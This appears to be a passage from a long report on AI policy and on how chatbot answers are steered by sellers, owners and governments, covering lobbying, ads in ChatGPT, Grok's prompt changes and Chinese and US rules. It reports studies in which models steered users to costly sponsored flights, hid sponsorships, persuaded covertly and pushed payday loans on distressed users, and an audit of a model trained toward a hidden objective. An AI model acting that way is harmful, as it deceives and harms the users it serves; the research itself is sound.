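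Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices that had asked to see it. He said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of Amodei's ideas were too new. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that a weak draft can become the starting point for negotiations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic soon said it would revise the bill.

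Amodei's essay came out six weeks after the leak and is stricter than the draft on both blocking models and state law. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have always wanted more than it thought Congress would pass. Its critics suspect that it says one thing in public and another in private. The revised bill should help settle whether they are right, especially if it includes the passages on liability and state law, which would burden Anthropic the most.

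### Companies that fight safety laws

The more familiar kind of lobbying aims to stop or weaken a law. California provides the best record of this so far, because two safety bills reached the governor within about a year.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made many of these changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

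Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which would have protected small firms. Newsom objected to this limit, among other things, because smaller models could be just as dangerous.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires much less. Developers of frontier models must publish information about their models, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a detailed safety framework. The law does not require outside audits or create the liability that SB 1047 would have created. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had made certain federal or European commitments.

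This record doesn't fit the idea that big AI companies generally use safety laws to drive startups out of business. SB 1047 would have cost the big companies money and left most small developers unaffected, and most of the big companies fought it, as the worked example predicts. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it came to mildly favour SB 1047, but only after lobbying to make the bill less costly. When it endorsed SB 53, it was already doing most of what that law requires.

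Experts on AI policy also seem more worried about weak laws than about excessive ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. They described several channels of influence:

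| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the companies' status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting came first, as it might in research. Control of information matters because officials often have to ask the companies what their models can do. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the public needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

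The interviews show what 17 well-informed people believed, not how often the companies succeeded. An interviewee may mention a channel but think it unimportant, so the table is not a ranking of the channels by their effect. The interviews also took place before Amodei's recent proposals, when the companies had asked for fewer specific laws.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI money went to both sides of the 2026 midterm elections. The best-known industry group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot donate to candidates. Its backers include technology executives and investors such as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It announced $125 million in donations and pledges for 2025. By late September 2026 it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. Innovation Council Action, which backs President Trump's AI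 policies, was also active on the industry side.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In all, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million.

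| Group | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125m | Donations and pledges for 2025 |
| Leading the Future | More than $31m | Cash left at the end of June 2026 |
| AI safety groups and individual donors | $48m | Spending by mid-October 2026 |
| Guardrails Alliance | $11.7m | Money raised by mid-October 2026 |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | $20m | One donation, in February 2026 |

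These amounts are incomplete and measure different things. Donors may not fulfil their pledges. Brockman, for example, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Groups may also leave some of what they raise unspent, and the figures leave out the last weeks before the vote. They show that both sides had tens of millions of dollars, but not which side spent more.

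*Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* (Gallagher, 2026) puts the combined political money from AI and cryptocurrency at more than $520 million. This total should not all be counted as AI money, because the crypto industry also spent heavily on the 2024 elections.

Leading the Future's early fundraising may have brought some of its opponents into politics. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began donating after he saw the fundraising. He feared that a rich and ruthless group would make politicians afraid to speak about AI. Other donors told her that this fear motivated them more than party loyalty or any particular policy.

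The spending fits Johnston's argument that parts of the industry have promoted the attacks on safety advocates because they want AI to stay unregulated. But that argument doesn't explain some of the harshest attacks on Anthropic's draft bill, which came from people who thought it regulated too little.

Companies don't always want the same thing as the people who run them or work for them. Brockman's first donation went to a group that campaigns against strict AI laws, yet on 30 November he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Earlier in the year, Brockman had opposed Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress from New York who supported states' right to pass AI safety laws. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, Pho and Waldron (2026) found that the OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds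 of thousands of dollars to Bores and the groups that backed him. Many AI company employees own shares in their employer, so strict laws could cost them money. The OpenAI employees' donations are hard to explain as an attempt to protect the company's profits, particularly as the policies they supported were closer to Anthropic's.

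## Could safety methods steer AI answers toward advertisers or owners?

Some critics fear that companies will use safety methods for *steering*, which means changing an AI system's answers through training, instructions or filters to favour someone's aims. A developer that can train a chatbot never to recommend crash diets can probably also train it to recommend one brand of vitamins.

### Four places to shape an answer

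The people who run a chatbot can shape its answers in four places. One is *preference training*, which comes after a model has learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents. People, or another model following written principles, compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a *reward model* to predict those choices by scoring each answer, then adjusts the chatbot until it tends to give high-scoring answers.

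The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the company adds before each conversation, usually without showing them to the user. *Filters* are separate programs that check the user's message or the chatbot's answer and can block either. Many chatbots also use *retrieval*, which means they search the web or a catalogue before they answer. The company decides what they can search and how to rank the results.

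| Place | A safety use | A commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Low scores for answers that encourage self-harm | High scores for answers that mention a sponsor |
| System prompt | Give a helpline number to anyone in crisis | Suggest a partner's flights |
| Filters | Block recipes for nerve gas | Block criticism of a big advertiser |
| Retrieval | Rank health agencies above anonymous blogs | Rank paying shops above the rest |

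A reward is just a number, and training works the same way whether that number reflects kindness to users or a sponsor's fee.

### What a sponsor's bonus does

The effect of preference training can be worked out exactly in a simple case. A developer wants high rewards but doesn't want to wreck the model's ability to write sensibly. So it maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The best solution is a standard result:

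tuned probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. A large β keeps the tuned model close to the original.

Suppose someone asks for running shoes, and the original model is equally likely to recommend either of two brands. With β = 1, a bonus of 1 for the sponsor's brand multiplies its odds by *e*, about 2.72, which raises its chance of being recommended from 50% to 73%. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.39 and raises the chance to 88%.

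The penalty explains why a bonus of 1 doesn't push the model all the way to the sponsor:

| Split | Average bonus | Penalty | Bonus minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 73:27 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 88:12 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 100:0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

A sponsor bonus can also hide a difference in quality. Suppose users prefer the rival brand, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than the sponsor's brand. Without a bonus, the AI model would recommend the rival 73% of the time. A sponsor bonus of 1 point cancels that advantage and makes the split 50:50, which looks neutral to anyone who doesn't know that the rival's shoes are better.

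Safety training uses the same arithmetic. If a dangerous answer starts with a probability of 50%, a reward of −5 cuts it to less than 1%. Real training only approximates the formula. No published experiment covered here has trained a chatbot to favour a sponsor this way. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, mention reward modelling as a possible route but tested only system prompts, which were enough to make chatbots favour a sponsor.

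### How often models favour the sponsor

Wu and colleagues had 23 models play a travel assistant on a booking site. The system prompt encouraged but did not require each model to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. The model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The team picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so the models' opinions of particular airlines could not explain the results.

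Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% to users who seemed poor. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently.

The models didn't misstate prices or flight times. But when users asked to book another airline and the models brought up a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which did best on the choice of flight, failed to disclose it 98% of the time.

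*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. These rates are imprecise because they depend on how another AI model classifies each reply. When three different AI models classified the same thousand replies, they produced sponsored rates of 47%, 65% and 71%.

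The size of the commission had little effect on GPT-3.5. Raising it from 1% to 20% changed the sponsored rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. The model seems to have followed the hint about sponsors, ignoring it mainly when the user clearly couldn't afford the flight, rather than working out how to earn the site the most money.

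Both teams also prompted the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, and then asked for advice as a person in financial trouble. Wu and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the loans at most 1% of the time, while every other model they tested did so at least 60% of the time. In the repeat, the two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000.

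The figures from the repeat may be somewhat too high because Maier and colleagues counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the reply warned against one. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, but that sample is too small to support the estimate. Even if it contained no warnings, the true share of warnings could easily be 5%. The rates would still be alarming after a correction of that size.

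The funders of Wu and colleagues' study included Meta and Coefficient Giving, which has ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's model, Claude, did best on two of the main tests but wasn't included in the repeat, so someone with no ties to Anthropic should check that result. The study is still a fair example of industry-linked money paying for research unwelcome to the industry, because its finding about disclosure was bad for Claude and its overall results were bad for anyone hoping to sell ads in chatbots, as Meta might.

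### Whether users notice

A model may recommend a sponsor's product without persuading anyone. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this on 2,012 people who read e-books. Each used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot to choose a book to receive from a real catalogue, in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". Afterwards they said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

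| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

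When participants named the books they thought were favoured, detection accuracy was the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but letting the chatbot argue for them nearly tripled their sales compared with the search page. The warning and labels reduced its success so little that chance could explain the drop. When the chatbot hid its aim, people chose sponsored books about a third less often, though a seller who fears exposure might still prefer to hide it.

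The harm to these readers was small. Salvi and colleagues let them swap the book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, only about 5 percentage points fewer kept them. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others. A company with an inferior product has more reason to pay for this kind of persuasion.

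An earlier, smaller experiment supports this. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers and tested it with 179 people. Even with a disclosure on the screen, about half the participants noticed no ads. People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, and they trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed the ads. A company that measured only user satisfaction would conclude that it should leave ads unlabelled.

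### Ads in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad sales at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, or less than a dollar a year for each weekly user. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and that ads were available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries and says there were 20,000 advertisers in late August.

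OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it labels ads and keeps them visually separate, and that advertisers never see anyone's conversations. It also said that during the test it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18 or place ads near topics such as health and politics.

OpenAI matches ads in ChatGPT to the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model infers what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction among advertisers.

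Other companies mostly keep ads and answers apart too, at least officially. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares their published policies and finds that the companies have settled on clearly labelled blocks of sponsored content. Microsoft sells ads in its Copilot search and answers. Perplexity, an AI search company, lets users buy products through its service but says advertisers can't pay to appear among related products. Google has shown ads with its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers since May 2025. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads. None of the systems in the comparison openly auctions space inside the text of an answer.

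Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that keeping ads out of the answers protects users much better than labeling them does. ChatGPT shows ads below the answer, so it is closer to the study's chatbot that only displayed sponsored books than to the one that argued for them. If OpenAI moved ads into the answers, users would lose most of that protection, even with the labels kept.

Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise. In March 2026 it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but this is weak evidence because people who don't notice steering have no reason to lose trust. OpenAI could also keep the promise as worded and still profit from shaping conversations. For example, ChatGPT could recommend no sponsor but often end answers about dinner by offering to compare meal kits, a topic that advertisers pay for. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI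 does this.

### Advertisers and acceptable content

Social media offers a precedent for subtler influence, in which advertisers affect what other people may publish. Advertisers want *brand safety*, meaning that their ads don't appear beside content that damages their reputation.

In 2017 the journalist Alexi Mostrous revealed that well-known brands' ads were running on websites and YouTube videos linked to terrorist groups. Procter & Gamble, PepsiCo and others stopped advertising on YouTube. *Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025) describes how YouTube responded by blocking ads on more keywords and making it harder for channels to earn advertising money. Video creators called the result the "adpocalypse". Many could no longer make a living from their videos, even though YouTube hadn't banned the videos.

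Two years later, a gunman attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, then set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which brought together large advertisers and platforms including Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. In 2020 GARM published a "brand safety floor", a shared definition of content that ads should never support, along with a scale of risk for other sensitive content. The topics included terrorism, piracy and a category called "debated sensitive social issue".

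Hill argues that GARM gave platforms a reason to remove too much. It rated informative content about sex as low-risk, but it also judged platforms by how often ads appeared beside harmful material and how well they removed violations. Leaving up something pornographic would make a platform look bad on those measures, but taking down a sex education video by mistake would not.

GARM also had benefits. Few people would want advertisers to fund terrorist videos, and according to WFA (2024), GARM's tools cut the share of ads that ran beside illegal or harmful content from 6.1% in 2020 to 1.7% in 2023. This is the WFA's own figure, however, and platforms might have improved without GARM.

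Advertisers' power also had limits. In 2019 Facebook's 100 largest advertisers supplied less than a fifth of its revenue. Hill found that Facebook used GARM to fend off civil rights groups, which had organised a boycott in 2020 and wanted stricter rules on hate speech. GARM's documents did not include the groups' opposition to racism. The companies and advertisers had agreed on what was safe for brands, and this only partly matched what was safe for the public.

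In August 2024 Elon Musk's X, formerly Twitter, sued the federation and several advertisers, accusing them of organising an illegal boycott. GARM closed within days, SHOOTonline reported, and the federation said the allegations had drained its resources. On 26 March 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case because X had not shown any harm that competition law covers, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). TechSpot adds that the dismissal is permanent. The ruling did not settle whether advertisers should have so much say over speech.

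In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it was developing brand-safety pilots for ChatGPT with DoubleVerify and IAS, two firms that check where ads appear. The pilots are meant to judge whether conversations suit an advertiser. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI also offers "Negative Phrases" to some advertisers with narrow requirements about where their ads run.

Keeping ads out of conversations about suicide benefits both users and advertisers. But OpenAI earns no advertising money from conversations where it doesn't allow ads, so it has a small incentive to make them shorter or blander. YouTube could only discourage people from making certain videos, whereas OpenAI controls ChatGPT's side of every conversation and could change it quickly. Subscriptions reduce this pressure because subscribers pay the same whatever they talk about.

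### Grok's instructions

An owner with opinions can steer a chatbot without any advertiser. The best-documented cases concern Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, which Musk founded.

In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, began publishing Grok's prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

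In June Musk called one of Grok's answers about political violence a "major fail" and said he was working on it. Early in July xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted the line but later mainly blamed other instructions, which had been active for 16 hours. Those told Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to fear offending people.

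That month the programmer Simon Willison also asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and showed that it searched X for Musk's opinions before answering. The steering came through retrieval. Willison found no instruction to run such a search and thought the behavior was probably unintended. xAI said the model had inferred that it should align itself with the company, and instructed it in a new prompt not to rely on Musk's or xAI's stated beliefs.

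Only the February instruction plainly protected the owner, and xAI disowned it. The cases don't prove that Musk ordered any particular change, but a few lines of English were enough to change what Grok told the public within hours. A state that could pressure the company could ask for such lines too.

They also show that prompts can be a clumsy way to steer answers. Users found the February instruction by asking for it, and the problems in May and July were obvious. An owner who used preference training instead would leave no written instruction for anyone to find.

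### Does safety research help the seller?

A company that wants to steer chatbot answers toward advertisers can do most of it through ordinary product work. Search companies were ranking results for money before chatbots existed. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) uses a short prompt that instructs a model to answer a question in three sentences, mention the advertiser exactly once and connect the two "very naturally". Tang and colleagues also used prompts to insert ads, and their chatbot's scores on some standard tests fell by only about 2%.

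But prompts work well only because models follow instructions, and safety researchers helped make them do so. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early and influential method of training AI on human preferences, partly out of concern for safety. Companies wanted obedient products anyway and would probably have found some way to make them. The research may have brought steerable chatbots forward by a few years, but a seller today has little to gain from stopping it or funding more of it.

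Better evidence for the critics comes from the *instruction hierarchy*, a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2024. It trains a model to put the system prompt above the user's instructions, so that users can't talk a company's chatbot into ignoring its rules. Maier and colleagues point out that this priority also strengthens a sponsor's hint. When users told the models to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still recommended the sponsored flight in 13 of 100 trials, the most of any model. This is a small result from one model, but it is what one would expect if a protection against misuse by users also made it harder for them to override a seller's instructions.

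Research on models' inner workings could give advertisers a new way to steer AI answers toward their products. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened this pattern, Claude brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything. Wu and colleagues note that a company could do the same for a sponsor's product at almost no running cost, if it could find a pattern for that product. They left this for others to test.

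Other safety work makes a model harder for a seller to steer. Claude 4.5 Opus refused to push payday loans on a person in trouble, although the system prompt encouraged it to. Maier and colleagues think this kind of training is the only control left for harmful products, because a desperate borrower can't shop around. Whether safety research helps the seller therefore depends on whether the model is trained to obey its operator or protect its users. A highly governable model will sell bad loans if its operator wants it to. A model that puts some of its users' interests above its instructions is less useful to a dishonest seller, but it is also harder for an honest company to correct if it gets those interests wrong.

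### Catching a steered model

Users have an easy defence against sponsored recommendations. Maier and colleagues found that asking first for a neutral comparison table, and then for the cheapest acceptable flight, cut these recommendations from 47% to 1% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models. This worked better than anything they tried on the company's side. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer lowered its rate from 45% to 26%.

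The method depends on the model having information on all the flights, as it did in the experiment. If the seller has skewed the search results and left out the cheap flight, the table will be just as misleading, however neatly it is laid out.

An auditor can do more by asking the same questions of a model with and without the suspected steering. In the running-shoe example, the auditor needs about 70 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 73%, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Detecting a shift from 50% to 52%, which takes a bonus of only 0.08, requires nearly 10,000 answers from each. If ten million people asked for shoes, that shift would still redirect 200,000 recommendations.

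The comparison also requires an unsteered version of the model. If the steering comes from a system prompt, an auditor can sometimes use the same model without the prompt through the developer's paid service. If the bonus was part of the training, only the company has the earlier model. Outsiders could instead compare answers from before and after a sponsor signed a contract, but companies update their models so often that other changes might explain the difference.

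Safety researchers have studied this harder case. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a team at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to score well with a flawed reward model, which, among other quirks, favored recipes with chocolate even when it didn't belong. Four other teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model, a task much like looking for a hidden sponsor's influence. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The team that could only talk to the model failed, and anyone checking ChatGPT from the outside today has the same limited access.

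## Could safety rules let governments steer AI answers?

China already openly uses safety rules to steer AI answers. Its rules for AI chatbots treat some political answers as a safety risk, alongside pornography, discrimination and invasions of privacy. Companies have to test for all of them together.

### China's test for political answers

China's Interim Measures of 2023 govern generative AI services directly, and supporting documents add the practical detail, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 now supplies much of that detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, several universities and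 a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. It is formally voluntary, but it supports the official registration of services that can shape public opinion, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it.

The standard names 31 risks. Three are plainly political:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
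- endangering national security or interests, or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability

Another entry covers anything else that laws and regulations prohibit. Most of the other entries would look normal in a Western company's policy. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* found the same mixture in an earlier document, which covered widely recognised risks such as copyright infringement alongside guidelines for answering questions about China's political system.

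| What assessors check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A company can't pass the last test with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics at all. The questions a general chatbot should answer must include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, and the chatbot may refuse at most 15 out of 300. It therefore has to answer some questions on these subjects without harming the national image. Researchers who count only refusals will miss any steering in those answers.

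Steering can begin before training, because a company may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". Assessors also need a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which they must update at least once a week. The standard specifies only the categories for these keywords, so what counts as a forbidden topic in practice can change within a week without any change in the law. CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies are competing so hard and releasing models so quickly.

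### What Chinese models say and refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused to answer substantially more often, gave shorter replies and were less accurate. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology or markets can't fully explain it. All the models refused more often when asked in Chinese than in English, but country of origin mattered more than language.

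Pan and Xu warn that their comparison does not prove regulation caused the refusals. A model trained on text from a censored internet could learn to avoid the same subjects without anyone at the company intending it. That would still result from government censorship, but less directly.

Refusals are also hard to interpret. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) examined how models answer questions about political figures in several languages. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, and the Russian systems GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. But DeepSeek's highest refusal rate was in Arabic, and Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Some apparent refusals were statements that the model had no information about the person.

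One way to tell censorship from ordinary caution is to remove the political details from a question and check whether the model then answers it. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses this method and gives an example in which Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused a request that was sensitive in China but complied with one that was sensitive in France.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) allows for each model's general caution by comparing its refusals of 58 harmful political requests with its refusals of 58 similarly harmful requests on other subjects. It tests four Chinese and four American models. Suppose the Chinese models refused 60% of the political requests and 50% of the others, while the American models refused 30% and 45%. The Chinese models would be 30 percentage points more likely to refuse political requests but only 5 points more likely to refuse the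 others, so 25 points of the gap would be specific to politics. There are 70 ways to label four of eight models "Chinese", so even the most lopsided result possible would have a p-value of about 1.4%. Eight models can therefore support only a tentative conclusion about a country's whole industry.

### The American government as examiner

The United States government has measured Chinese censorship too. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek gave "4 times as many inaccurate and misleading" answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models. The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals,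 Warn Researchers* reported that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party claims in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

NIST later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These scores come from a larger set of questions, so they don't show that Kimi is more censored than DeepSeek V3.1.

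NIST had an interest in the result of its DeepSeek evaluation. Its announcement quoted the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The test also measures agreement with only one government, China's, so a model that repeated the US government's talking points could get an excellent score. The finding about Chinese models is still credible, because Pan and Xu found a similar pattern with different questions.

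Models from countries without China's rules are not neutral either. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and judged how positive each description was. The results differed between regions, and American models differed from one another on progressive values.

### The order against "woke AI"

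*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Trump issued in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful and indicate uncertainty. They must also be neutral and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If an agency ends a contract because the seller broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the seller pays for removing the model.

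Unlike China's rules, which cover services to the public, the order covers only what the government buys, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market. But a company may find it cheaper to sell everyone the same model than to build a separate one for federal agencies, so the government's preferences could still affect the answers other users get.

The order does not say how to measure neutrality, and its two principles can conflict. Its description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately explained the research on unconscious bias could satisfy the first principle, but a hostile official could judge that it broke the second.

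The White House budget office (OMB) issued its guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December 2025. It repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes the principle more even-handed but vaguer. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

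In practice the guidance mostly asks for documents. Every seller must supply an acceptable use policy, a description of the model, help for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. These requests are sensible. For example, an official who had seen Grok's system prompt in February 2025 would have found the instruction that protected Elon Musk.

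Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the guidance is too weak. Agencies have to revise existing contracts only where practicable, sellers evaluate their own models, and complaints often go only to the seller. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was part of a coalition that told the budget office that Grok violated the order, citing, among other things, its claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. As of March 2026, the government was still expanding its use of Grok.

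Officials may have had a good reason to keep Grok, or may have judged later versions acceptable. But the case shows how a vague rule can let an agency drop one chatbot for being woke and keep another whose bias the administration minds less.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also press companies to remove restrictions. In a January 2026 memo quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for models without ideological "tuning" and "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In the same memo, he ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, according to Defense One (2026). NPR's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reported that Hegseth said the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke".

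Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons, saying AI was not yet reliable enough, or for mass domestic surveillance, which it said violated fundamental rights. After months of talks failed, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing business with it, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

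Two courts have since disagreed. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and blocked the wider bans. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'". The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it could not punish the company for its criticism.

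On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the charge of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make military operations fail (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026)), which had not decided by 20 November whether to do so. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

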